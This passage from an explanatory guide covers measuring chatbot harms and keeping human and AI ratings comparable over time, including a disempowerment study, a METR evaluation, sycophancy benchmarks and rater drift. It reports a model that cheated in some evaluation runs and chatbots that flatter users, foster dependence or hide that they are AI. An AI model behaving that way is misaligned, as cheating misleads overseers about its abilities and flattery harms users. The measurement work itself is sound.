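Under the step 2 rubric, raters consider the conversation as a whole. One problematic exchange every 5 to 10 messages counts as a high density, while one in more than 20 usually doesn't count as a pattern. Raters assign a higher severity when the stakes are high, as in medical decisions, and a lower one when the user pushes back. Developers who already rate single replies could use this method to rate longer items.

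The next table shows how common each kind was. The mild and moderate figures are approximate readings from a chart Anthropic published with its summary of the study.

| Kind of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
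| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Action distortion potential was the most common kind at the moderate level and the rarest at the severe level, so which problem looks biggest depends on the severity threshold the developer chooses. Severe vulnerability was more common than any of the three kinds, at about 1 conversation in 300.

The rates also differ by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so the overall rate mostly reflects people who weren't discussing anything personal. If more programmers signed up, the overall rate would fall even if the rate within each topic stayed the same. Developers who track such a rate should report it by topic.

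Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. This assumes that other chatbots and their users resemble Claude and its users, which the researchers doubt, and that the AI rater's severe ratings are right.

### How far to trust the AI rater

To check Opus, one person rated 50 English conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 labels. Opus chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a loose test, because a rater that marked everything "moderate" would pass it on every label except "none", and because moderate and severe are only one level apart. Since one person provided all the labels, we don't know how often two people would have agreed.

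The bigger problem is that the researchers included many conversations that looked severe, because a random sample would have contained almost none. This is a sensible way to test whether Opus recognizes severe cases, but it can't measure how often Opus wrongly marks an ordinary conversation as severe. If that happened in 1 of every 2,000 conversations, about two-thirds of the reported cases of severe reality distortion potential would be false alarms. The screening step may reduce false alarms by removing most ordinary conversations first, but the researchers didn't test this.

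At least one scale produced many false alarms. The researchers grouped the kinds of authority users gave the AI, and the second most common group contained users who did the opposite, making the AI call them "Master" or act as their servant.

Errors in the other direction seem smaller. The researchers ran both the screener and Opus on 5,000 user-rated conversations, and the screener discarded about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale.

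The researchers had only a handful of clear examples on which to test the signs of actual harm. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have flagged many more conversations. It flagged 1 conversation in 2,100 for reality distortion, so false alarms can't be more common than that, but many of those flags could still be wrong.

Privacy rules limited the study to single transcripts, which matters most for these signs of harm. If someone follows the AI's advice, regrets it a month later and never mentions it again, the conversation doesn't show the harm. The same is true if someone never realizes that a belief is false. The researchers therefore consider their rates of actual harm a lower bound. This holds for harm that shows up later, provided false alarms don't offset the missed cases.

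### Why users' own ratings don't settle it

The simplest system-level measure would be to ask users whether they were satisfied. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 563,612 Claude conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. About 80% of the ratings were positive. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential got thumbs up more often than average.

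The pattern changed in transcripts that showed signs of actual harm. Approval was substantially below average for value judgement and action distortion, but above average for reality distortion, where users had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them.

The study offers only weak evidence that people come to dislike bad advice once they have acted on it. The AI rater often identified actual harm by the user's expressions of regret, and someone who has just written that they regret following the AI's advice is unlikely to click thumbs up. Users who acted on equally bad advice without regretting it may not have been counted. The value judgement figure is especially doubtful, because the researchers couldn't find a clear example of this kind of actual harm when they tried to test the classifier.

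The result for reality distortion does not have this problem, and it is the most worrying for anyone who relies on user approval. A user who wrongly believes that the neighbors are spying on them can be as satisfied as one who has learned something true, so no survey at the end of the conversation, however large, will distinguish them.

Caution is also warranted because people who click on thumbs are a self-selected minority, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. The study has no ratings from the same users of a less flattering reply. It also found that disempowerment potential in these rated conversations rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The same classifiers rated the whole period, so a change in the AI rater can't explain the rise, but a change in who leaves feedback could.

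The researchers also tested whether a preference model, or reward model, favors disempowering replies. They had Opus write 3,600 conversations, each ending in a message that invited a disempowering reply. They kept the 360 that most often got one from a model told to be as validating and directive as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus judged whether each reply supported the distortion.

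The researchers next tested best-of-N sampling, in which a preference model scores N replies to the same message and the highest-scoring reply is chosen. A larger N selects more strongly for replies the preference model scores highly. They compared a standard preference model, trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, with two artificial ones. One always picked disempowering replies where it could, and the other always avoided them where it could. As N grew, selection by the standard model barely changed the share of disempowering replies.

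So this preference model didn't have the bias found in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it didn't correct the problem either. That matters to a developer who hopes that training on approval will remove such behavior.

The test is hard to interpret because Opus sometimes judged nearly identical replies differently, and some of its labels are debatable. In one example, a user who hasn't eaten by 1pm and has a report due asks the AI to "just decide". One reply tells them to stop and eat. Another also tells them to eat, but adds that they know their situation best and asks what sounds doable. The preference model strongly preferred the first reply, which Opus labeled disempowering. Many people in that position would prefer it too, and they might be right.

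### Estimating a rare problem

The study's difficulty with false alarms would affect any AI rater that looks for something rare. Suppose that 76 of 100,000 conversations have a severe problem, the rate that Sharma and colleagues report for reality distortion potential. An AI rater catches 96% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 73 + 999 = 1,072 conversations. The rater is right about 99% of the time, but 93% of its flags are false alarms. (A rater that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time, which is why accuracy is a poor measure here.)

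The developer sees only the 1,072 flags. To estimate the true number, people check 200 random flagged conversations and 2,000 random unflagged ones.

| AI's rating | Conversations | Checked by people | Confirmed | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,072 | 200 | 14 (7%) | 75.0 |
| Not flagged | 98,928 | 2,000 | 1 (0.05%) | 49.5 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,200 | 15 | 124.5 |

The estimate is about 125 cases, which is far better than 1,072, but about 49 of them come from one human label. Each confirmed case among the flagged conversations represents about 5 conversations, while the only one among the unflagged conversations represents 49. If the person who judged that case had chosen "moderate" instead of "severe", the estimate would have been 75. One more such case would have raised it to 174. When the count is one, the 95% interval for the true average count is about 0.03 to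 5.6, so the AI rater may have missed anywhere from 1 to about 275 cases.

In this example it missed 3. A random check of 2,000 conversations has only about a 6% chance of including any of them, so the developer in the table was unlucky. In the other 94% of samples, people find no missed cases and the estimate is about 75, which is almost exactly right. But the developer can't know that, because finding no cases in 2,000 is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.15%, or 148 missed cases, which is twice the number found.

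More human checking at random is a hopeless way to reduce this uncertainty. With 3 cases in 98,928 conversations, people would have to read about 33,000 on average for each one they found. The developer has better options:

- Sample according to the AI rater's score. If people check 1,000 of the 5,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores and 1,000 of the remaining 93,928, each case in the first group stands for only 5 conversations. But each case in the second now stands for 94, so this helps only if the rater's near misses contain most of the missed cases.
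- Add a second AI rater that makes different mistakes, and have people check whatever either one flags. This shrinks the number of missed cases, while the random check of the rest continues.
- Have several people independently judge any case found among the unflagged conversations, since so much depends on it.

Whichever of these the developer chooses, the report should give the number of confirmed cases with the estimate. For example, "about 125 cases, estimated from 15 confirmed" is much more informative than "0.12%".

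### Correcting many AI ratings with a few human ones

Statisticians call a general version of this correction prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in 2023. The developer has an AI rating f(x) for each of N items, and for a separate random sample of n items both an AI rating and a human label y. To estimate the average human label, which for yes-or-no ratings is a share, the developer calculates

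θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)).

The first term is the AI's estimate from the N items that only it rated. The second is the AI's average error on the n items that people also rated. If the AI rates too leniently, the second term is negative and lowers the combined estimate.

An approximate 95% confidence interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 · √( Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n ),

where Var is the variance. N is usually so large that the first part hardly matters. The width then depends on how much the AI's errors vary, not on how much the items vary, which is the source of the method's advantage.

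Suppose an AI rater approves 84% of 50,000 replies. People and the AI then both rate another 1,000 replies chosen at random. People approve 60 that the AI rejects and reject 20 that it approves, so the AI's approval rate on this sample is 4 points too low. The corrected estimate is 84 + 4 = 88%, with an interval of about 86.2% to 89.8%. The human labels alone would have given about 88% plus or minus 2.0 points, so the 50,000 AI ratings narrowed the interval about as much as 300 extra human labels would have.

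That is a modest return, because the AI and the people disagreed on 8% of the replies. If they had disagreed on only 2%, the AI ratings would have made the sample of 1,000 as good as one of nearly 5,000. If they had disagreed on 12.3%, as DeepMind's fact-checker did with its experts, the interval would have been wider than with the human labels alone. A refinement solves this by using

θ̂ = (average human label) + λ · (AI's average on the N items − AI's average on the n items),

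with a weight λ between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the AI. The developer estimates the best weight from the data, so that with a large enough sample a poor AI rater does no harm.

The calculation for the rare problem works the same way, except that it weights flagged and unflagged conversations by group size, because people checked flagged ones at a higher rate. The AI counted 1,072 cases, and the human checks removed 997 false alarms and added 49 missed cases.

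The interval is valid only under certain conditions.

- The human-rated items are a random sample of the same population that the AI rated. Unequal sampling is fine if the developer knows each item's chance of selection and weights by it. A test set with extra severe cases, like the one for the disempowerment study, doesn't qualify without such weights.
- The human-rated items are held-out data, which the developer hasn't used to train the AI rater or adjust its prompt. Otherwise the correction will be too small.
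- The same version of the AI rater, with the same prompt, rated both sets. A silent update between the two invalidates the correction.
- The items are independent. If a few users account for many of the conversations, the developer should sample users instead.
- The human sample contains enough disagreements for the usual normal approximation. The example with a single missed case clearly fails this condition, and would need a method for small counts.

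Even a valid interval describes only the average rating these people would have given if they had rated everything. If they share a mistake, the method reproduces it with a narrow margin of error. If they see the AI's rating before giving their own, the formula will treat some of the AI's mistakes as correct.

The method also corrects an average without correcting individual ratings. A developer could use it to estimate that 3% of a chatbot's conversations are harmful, but not to identify which ones. It can't turn a rating of one thing into a rating of another, either. Even a perfectly corrected share of acceptable steps isn't the share of clean runs, and a perfectly corrected rating of transcripts doesn't measure what users did after the conversation ended.

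### One set of runs, three results

Even when every run has the right rating, the developer has to decide how to combine the ratings, and this choice can matter more than the raters' errors. METR summarizes a model's abilities by its time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated in some runs. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted those runs.

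A run in which the model cheated can count as a failure, as a success, or not at all. Counting it as a failure generally gives the shortest time horizon, and counting it as a success gives the longest. The choice can change the result by a factor of more than 20 because the horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%. If the rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in it moves that crossing a long way. For example, if a model's success rate drops by 5 percentage points every time task length doubles, adding 10 points to the rate moves the crossing by two doublings, which makes the time horizon four times as long.

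The best way to count runs in which the agent cheated depends on the question. A company that wants to hand real work to the agent should count them as failures, because the agent didn't do the work. But this may understate the model's capability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving those runs out could make the model look better than it is, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. When the results differ this much, the only fair summary is to give all of them, with the share of runs that involved cheating.

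The same choice exists for conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 26 models encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users, failing to disclose that they are AI when a user treats them as a person, or presenting themselves as a replacement for human relationships. The test used 969 opening messages, taken or adapted from real conversations with ChatGPT. An AI rater checked each reply against the rules that the opening message might tempt a model to break, about three on average. The best model, Grok 4.7, broke the rule in 13.8% of these checks, but it broke at least one rule in 32.2% of its replies. The second figure is closer to what a user would notice.

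### What short conversations leave out

Huang and colleagues also tested 16 models on 229 longer conversations where ChatGPT's first reply was fine but a later one broke a rule. All 15 models tested on both opening replies and longer conversations broke at least one rule in a larger share of the conversations. Grok 4.7, for example, broke a rule in 32% of opening replies and 39% of conversations. Some of this increase occurs because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to break a rule.

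The models ranked similarly on opening replies and on longer conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean the same order), so opening replies are a useful guide. But Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth place to eleventh and Claude Opus 4.6 from sixth to fourteenth, mainly because they used flattery and artificially human speech far more often in the longer conversations. A developer choosing between models on opening replies alone would have picked these two over several that did better in longer conversations.

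"Longer" here means two to five turns, whereas many of the worst conversations in the disempowerment study lasted dozens or hundreds of exchanges. The conversations were also ones that users had already had with ChatGPT. At each turn, Huang and colleagues gave the model the real conversation so far, including ChatGPT's replies, and asked for the next reply, so the test in effect rates single replies with more context. Because the user was reacting to ChatGPT and never saw the tested model's replies, the test can't show whether that model's flattery would have made the user more dependent by the fifth turn.

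Huang and colleagues' benchmark covers only the rules in their design code that a rater can check in a single response. They explicitly excluded rules about the whole system or its long-term use, such as those against excessive notifications and those in favor of letting users limit their time. A chatbot could therefore pass every check and still send ten notifications a day to someone trying to use it less.

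Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in its own product's safeguards, which work mainly on single exchanges and so may miss patterns that emerge over time. The company suggests studying users instead of messages. Sharma and colleagues recommend analyzing several sessions by the same person, interviewing users and running randomized trials.

Linking sessions means keeping more personal data for longer, and people who agree to interviews may differ from other users. Researchers could run a randomized trial that gives some users an assistant that hands decisions back to them, then ask all users months later what they regret. Of these methods, the trial would come closest to measuring the outcome that matters, but the developer may have replaced the model by the time the answers arrive.

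## Keeping human ratings comparable as raters and criteria change

Ratings can track an assistant over several months only if they mean the same thing throughout. Suppose raters approved 78% of a chatbot's replies in March and 84% in June. The chatbot may have improved, but changes among the raters could produce the same figures. The raters may have become better at the task, grown more tired, or changed their minds about what counts as a good reply. Different people may also be rating in June, some of them more lenient.

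Each of these changes leaves a different sign in the data and needs a different response:

| Change | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Raters gain skill | The same people match more reference labels than before | Retest whether they still need AI help |
| Raters tire | Accuracy falls towards the end of a session | Shorten the sessions |
| Criteria move | The same people rate old items differently, often on one criterion | Revise the rubric and rescore old items |
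| The pool changes | Returning raters rate as before, but new ones differ | Adjust for how strict each rater is |

The signs can overlap. Someone who learns how a rubric treats borderline cases will match more reference labels and also rate old items differently.

### Criteria that change as people rate

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) coined the term criteria drift in a test of EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs. Nine industry practitioners each had up to 40 minutes to write checks for a prompt that asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out well-known people and things from tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, which the participants edited. They then marked outputs good or bad so the tool could select the checks that best matched their marks.

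Five of the nine participants changed their criteria after they started grading. They added criteria when they saw kinds of mistakes they hadn't thought of, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants, for example, had a rule that everything the model picked out must be a proper noun. At first they rejected any output that broke the rule. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to accept outputs in which most of the items were proper nouns. Another participant began to wonder whether the model should list "Nike" when the tweet only contained "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

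Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but also need to grade outputs to work out their criteria. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria and found this useful, but one of them still made changes later.

The researchers doubt that criteria would settle if people graded for longer. The participants were adapting their criteria to this particular model's behavior, so a new model or prompt could start the process again. The researchers compare this to teachers revising a rubric as they find common errors, and to courts refining their standards as new cases arrive. The study didn't test whether criteria eventually settle, since nobody graded for more than 40 minutes. The participants were also inventing criteria for an unfamiliar task, and raters who get a finished rubric may drift less. But developers regularly replace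 their models, so even raters with settled criteria will see new kinds of mistakes.

Experience with criteria doesn't guarantee better judgement. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluated chatbot answers in several rounds. Over the first two, they became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate, and they often confused one criterion with another. In the second round they paid more attention to references, but tended to judge credibility by the number of sources rather than whether the sources were genuine or relevant.

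### Rating the same idea twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured how much people's ratings of the same item change over time. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate six AI-generated research ideas and one idea from a published paper in their field, from 0 to 10. They then tuned their AI system to these ratings and had it select six ideas again from the same pool. A median of 23 days after the first round, the participants rated the new selection and the same published idea, which they had not known they would see again.

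The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, but the unchanged idea scored 0.44 points higher, so the increase isn't evidence that the tuning worked. After subtracting each participant's own shift on the unchanged idea, the researchers got a change of −0.16 for the AI ideas (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45). They conclude that tuning a system to one round of human ratings produces gains that don't last.

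The design is excellent, but the data don't support so strong a conclusion. The 0.44 rise could be due to chance (−0.12 to 1.01), and the corrected interval includes gains larger than the original 0.29. The AI ideas also provide a rough check on whether participants became more lenient. On average, 2.8 of the six appeared in both rounds. The ideas that appeared in only one round account for a gain of 0.57, which leaves almost no change for the repeated ones. If participants had become more lenient in general, the repeated AI ideas should have risen too. Participants may have rated the published idea higher because they recognized it, which would make it a poor measure of their leniency towards new ideas.

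The study is more convincing on how inconsistent individual raters are. One person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 to show with confidence that their opinion had changed. Repeating one item per rater can reveal a shift in a large group, but it is too noisy to check a particular person.

Zhang and colleagues also found no significant change in how much weight participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity. This doesn't contradict the EvalGen study, because the Duke participants rated eight preset qualities and could not add others.

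### Practised raters in the third DeepMind wave

Jain and colleagues collected a third wave of ratings from their pool of fact-checkers. Without AI help, individual raters matched the expert labels on 82.7% of the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, unassisted accuracy was 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second wave.

Showing raters the search results and quoted evidence had been the best option, but it no longer made a significant difference. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). This makes sense, since the AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences and following it could now hurt raters' accuracy more.

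The researchers ran the groups with and without help at the same time, so the finding of harm doesn't depend on why raters had improved. But people could join more than one group, so some unassisted raters may have seen the AI's evidence in another one. The finding about evidence is less certain, because the drop in its estimated benefit, from about six points to at most about two, could easily be chance.

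Jain and colleagues attribute the better unassisted accuracy to practice, both on their own task and on similar tasks for other teams. That is plausible, but they compared group averages rather than following the same people, so other explanations remain:

- **Selection.** If half of the first-wave raters were right 82.7% of the time and the other half 67.5%, the average would be 75.1%. If only the better half returned, accuracy would rise to 82.7% without anyone learning anything. Such a clean split is very unlikely, but weaker raters may well have dropped out more often.
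- **Repeated sentences.** All three waves used the same sentences. Someone who took part in everything, at average speed, would have met roughly one in ten of the third-wave sentences elsewhere in the project. Even perfect recall of the right answers would add only about 2.5 points, so this can't be the main explanation.
- **Effort.** Raters completed 25.2 ratings an hour in the first wave and 13.0 in the third. But the second figure includes the groups that had AI material to read, so we can't tell whether unassisted raters also slowed down.
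- **Timing.** The waves took place at different times, when raters may have found different web pages or had better tools of their own.

With practice, a rater may also learn that the rubric accepts any uncontradicted claim, and so match more labels without getting better at finding facts.

Practice probably explains much of the rise in accuracy, because the same pool of raters had done a lot of fact-checking between waves. To confirm this, the researchers would need to compare the same people's earlier and later accuracy, hire some newcomers for the third wave and give everyone new sentences.

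### How exam boards monitor their scorers

Testing organizations have dealt with this problem for decades because they hire people to score essays and need to compare the results across years. They use the term "rater drift" for a change in how scorers apply the standard.

A common safeguard is to mix responses that experts have already scored into a rater's normal work. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* explains that organizations use the results to decide whether to retrain a rater, rescore their work or dismiss them. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (2007) used benchmark essays in this way to look for changes in severity, accuracy and use of the scale. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford analyzed the 2002 exam and reported that some raters'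 accuracy changed significantly as scoring progressed.

Another safeguard is trend scoring, in which current raters score old responses again. NAEP, the US National Assessment of Educational Progress, gives current scorers a pool of responses from an earlier assessment. NCES, the federal statistics agency responsible for NAEP, says agreement between the old and new scores should be within 8 percent of the agreement between raters in the earlier year for questions worth two or three points, and within 10 percent for questions worth four to six points.

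NCES also reports no comparison when the change is too large. For example, it has no cross-year figures for the arts in 2008, when scoring procedures changed, or for writing in 2011, when students first took the test on computers. AI developers would do well to leave similar gaps in their charts, since a line connecting two different measurements is misleading.

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, warn that the choice of old papers to rescore can make scorers seem stricter or more lenient than they are. Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's replies are good, and that raters judge good and bad replies correctly 90% of the time. They will approve 26% of replies. The developer takes 100 approved and 100 rejected replies and has equally accurate raters score them again. These raters will approve about 65 of the first hundred and 12 of the second,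 so approval falls from 50% to 39% even though the new raters are no stricter. This happens because nearly a third of the approved replies were bad ones approved by mistake, and the second raters reject most of them.

Drawing old items at random avoids the problem. If the developer needs extra examples of a rare score, *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) shows that reweighting the results gives the right value on average, although the usual significance tests may still be wrong. Donoghue and Sgammato recommend comparing the later re-rating with how a second rater would have scored the same items originally. Suppose raters approved 100 replies in March, and only 65 of them are approved again in June. If a second rater in March would also have approved only 65, the June result is not evidence of drift.

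### Adjusting for strict and lenient raters

Raters can differ so much that a change of raters affects scores more than a change in the product. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters scored the same 148 team submissions, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Because every rater scored every submission, these differences canceled out in comparisons between teams. But if the strictest rater had left before the next batch, the average would have risen by about 0.46 points with no improvement in the submissions.

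Testing organizations often handle this with a many-facet Rasch model, which Engelhard and Myford (2003), in *Monitoring Faculty Consultant Performance in the Advanced Placement English Literature and Composition*, applied to essay scorers. In the version that *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses for ratings of summaries, the chance that a rater gives a score of c + 1 rather than c depends on four quantities:

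log( Pr(c + 1) / Pr(c) ) = θ − ρ − δ − τ.

Here θ is the quality of the item, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, and τ the difficulty of getting from c to c + 1. The model estimates all four from the ratings. If an average rater would approve a reply 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), a rater whose ρ is one unit higher would approve it about 60% of the time (odds of 4/e, or about 1.5 to 1).

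The model can separate rater severity from reply quality only if the ratings overlap, for example when returning raters score new replies or new raters score old ones. If June's raters and replies are all new, a high approval rate could come from lenient raters or good replies, and there is no statistical way to tell which.

Simple versions of the model also assume that a rater's severity stays fixed, which is false when raters drift. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticizes this assumption and proposes a more flexible alternative. A cruder solution is to estimate each rater's severity separately for each month, if the rater has scored enough items.

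In well-run programs, the remaining drift may be small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* found that some essay scoring became slightly stricter over time and some moderately more lenient. The cumulative effect on students was less than one point, on tests with score ranges of 432–582 points. This is a testing company's summary of its own study, but the result is believable for trained and monitored scorers. Drift is probably larger among people recruited online to rate chatbots for an hour.

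### Splitting a six-point rise

The developer of the chatbot whose approval rate rose from 78% to 84% rated 2,000 replies each month, replaced half of its raters in April and revised the rubric in May. To find out what caused the rise, in June the developer draws 2,000 of March's replies at random and mixes them with the new ones. It gives half of the combined set to raters using the old rubric and half to raters using the new one.

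| Replies from | Raters | Rubric | Ratings | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | March | Version 1 | 2,000 | 78% |
| March | June | Version 1 | 1,000 | 81% |
| March | June | Version 2 | 1,000 | 82% |
| June | June | Version 2 | 2,000 | 84% |

Each row differs from the one above in one respect. So the change of raters accounts for 3 points, the new rubric for 1 and the replies themselves for 2. In general,

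apparent change = (new items now − old items now) + (old items now − old items then),

where the first bracket is the real change and the second is the change in the raters and their rubric.

The correction also makes the result less certain. The apparent rise of 6 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 3.6 to 8.4, which is entirely above zero. The corrected rise of 2 points has an interval of about −0.9 to 4.9, so the new chatbot may be no better than the old one.

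The developer can also split up the 3 points that come from the raters. Suppose returning raters approved 78% of the March replies in March and 79% of them in June, while new raters approved 83% in June. With equal numbers of returning and new raters, the returning raters account for half a point of the rise, and replacing the others accounts for 2.5 points. Adjusting for rater severity would then help more than retraining.

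All of this measures the improvement by June's standard. If June's raters applied version 1 of the rubric to June's replies and approved 80%, compared with 81% of March's replies, the chatbot would have improved by the new rubric and got slightly worse by the old one. The developer should then report both results. It should also leave out old replies whose correct rating has changed because the facts have, such as an answer about who holds a particular office.

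### A working procedure

1. **Let the criteria move before rating starts.** For NAEP, specialists use 200 sample responses per question to refine the scoring guide and choose training examples, as NCES describes. A developer can have its raters grade a few dozen outputs and discuss them before it fixes the rubric.
2. **Number every version of the rubric.** Each rating should carry the version, the rater, the time, the position in the session and any AI help the rater saw. Small changes in wording count as new versions, since the Center for Assessment reports that clearer wording has improved agreement between raters by up to 30%.
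3. **Seed reference items.** About one item in 20 could have an expert label that the raters can't see. With 1,000 ratings a week, the developer gets 50 checks, enough to measure 80% accuracy to within about 11 points. After four weeks the margin is about 5.5 points. An individual who rates 28 items will meet only one or two, so these checks measure the group. The seeded items need regular replacement because raters may remember them.
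4. **Rescore old items whenever the rubric changes.** The sample should be random, and the raters should not know which items are old. The AI rater needs the same test, for a new rubric may have little effect on it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of the criteria, but the AI rater reversed its verdict on only 16.8% of one model's replies and 32.2% of another's.
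5. **Decide in advance when to break the trend.** If agreement on old items falls outside a set limit, the developer should start a new series or rescore enough of the old one to connect the two.
6. **Retest AI help on a schedule.** The simplest way is to give a random tenth of items to raters without help, all the time. If the unassisted raters catch up with the assisted ones, or overtake them, the developer should change the display or remove it.

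### Error to remove or learning to keep

Testing organizations treat drift as error because a student's score shouldn't depend on the year someone read the essay. Donoghue and Sgammato say that in extreme cases a testing program may have to drop a question whose scoring has changed. Shankar and colleagues see changing criteria as part of how people work out what they want, and they question whether a fixed set of correct labels exists. Zhang and colleagues take a middle position. They hold that people's priorities are stable but their overall generosity changes, so developers should keep measuring it.

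Insisting on consistency can make ratings less accurate. One EvalGen participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with their earlier marks. Those labels would look reliable in any test of agreement, but they record a judgement the participant no longer held.

But raters can also change their criteria because they have got used to a model's faults. The participants who relaxed their proper-noun rule may have realized that it was too strict, or a weak model that kept breaking it may have lowered their standards. Rescoring old items can't show which happened, because raters who have got used to a fault will accept it in old outputs too.

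When experienced raters become more lenient, a developer can test whether the change is an improvement by giving the same outputs to them and to newcomers who have the new rubric but haven't seen the model's usual mistakes. If the newcomers agree with the relaxed ratings, the change is probably worth keeping. If they object to faults that the experienced raters now accept, the developer should ask the experienced raters for a reason other than how often the model makes those mistakes.

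## Telling a change in the AI rater from a change in the product

AI-rater drift is a change in how an AI rater scores the same items. It can happen overnight, when the provider updates the model or a colleague edits the prompt, and the people who read the scores may never hear about it. Human raters usually change gradually, and a developer can ask them why.

Suppose an AI rater gives a chatbot's replies an average score of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a month later the average is 0.74. If the chatbot got worse, the developer should undo its latest change. But if the rater got stricter, undoing that change could throw away a good version, and the developer should fix the measurement instead. A rater that gets more lenient is harder to notice because it can hide a real decline in the chatbot.

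### What an update does to the scores

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI raters score 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000. The raters included five pairs of an older and a newer model from the same company. On average, two of the newer models scored the essays higher than their predecessors did, by 45 and 125 points, and three scored them lower, by 19, 71 and 133 points. The largest shift was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. A school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its students' writing appear to decline by three quarters of a standard deviation, although the essays were the same.

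The school would not have found the problem with the usual check on an AI rater, which is its correlation with human scores. That correlation was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 raters, because adding a constant to every score does not change it.

Developers can't predict whether a new version of an AI rater will be stricter or more lenient. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the common belief that newer raters are stricter by having them score machine learning research proposals. Moving from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 made the scores more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, while moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 made them stricter by 0.45. Newer raters aren't reliably better either. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found steady gains across versions in some model families and large fluctuations in others. *When the Judge Changes,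 So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of MiniMax's models as raters on four datasets and found no significant improvement at any step.

An AI rater's verdicts can vary without any update. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that rerunning an unchanged rater altered the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. Most of these changes canceled out, so the total score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, while switching to another rater moved it by up to four. The study used one pair of models, chosen because they were closely matched, and outcomes would probably be more stable for an unequal pair. But a developer who reads individual verdicts will often see changes and can't treat each one as drift.

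A developer can pin the rater by requesting a dated version of the model instead of the newest one. This helps, but the provider can withdraw that version. One of Sunkavalli's raters became unavailable partway through the study, and it failed all 12 of the fixed test essays that Sunkavalli used to check for such changes. Zhang and Yang also warn that a dated version doesn't guarantee frozen weights, which a developer gets only by running an open model on its own machines. Even with a pinned model, the prompt can change, and *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports that small edits to a rater's prompt can shift an evaluation's conclusions.

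### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

A developer who can't rule out drift has to watch for it. The natural way is to have the rater score the same items repeatedly and run a significance test on the recent scores after each new score.

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it. With 27 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%. Tests on overlapping data are not independent, so the chance rises more slowly, but it keeps rising as long as monitoring continues.

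In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a rolling test at the 5% level, which Li describes as standard industry practice, on simulated streams of 1,200 items in which nothing changed. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams. On 60 streams where the rater did change, it seemed to detect the change quickly, but in 16 of them the alarm came before the change.

A developer can decide in advance how many tests to run and divide the acceptable chance of a false alarm among them. Testing weekly for a year at the 0.1% level gives at most a 5.2% chance of any false alarm. This is simple and often good enough, but the schedule is fixed, so if the rater changes the day after a check, the developer won't notice for six days. Li uses a method that lets the developer check after every item.

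### Betting against "no change"

Li's system has two monitors, one for the product and one for the rater.

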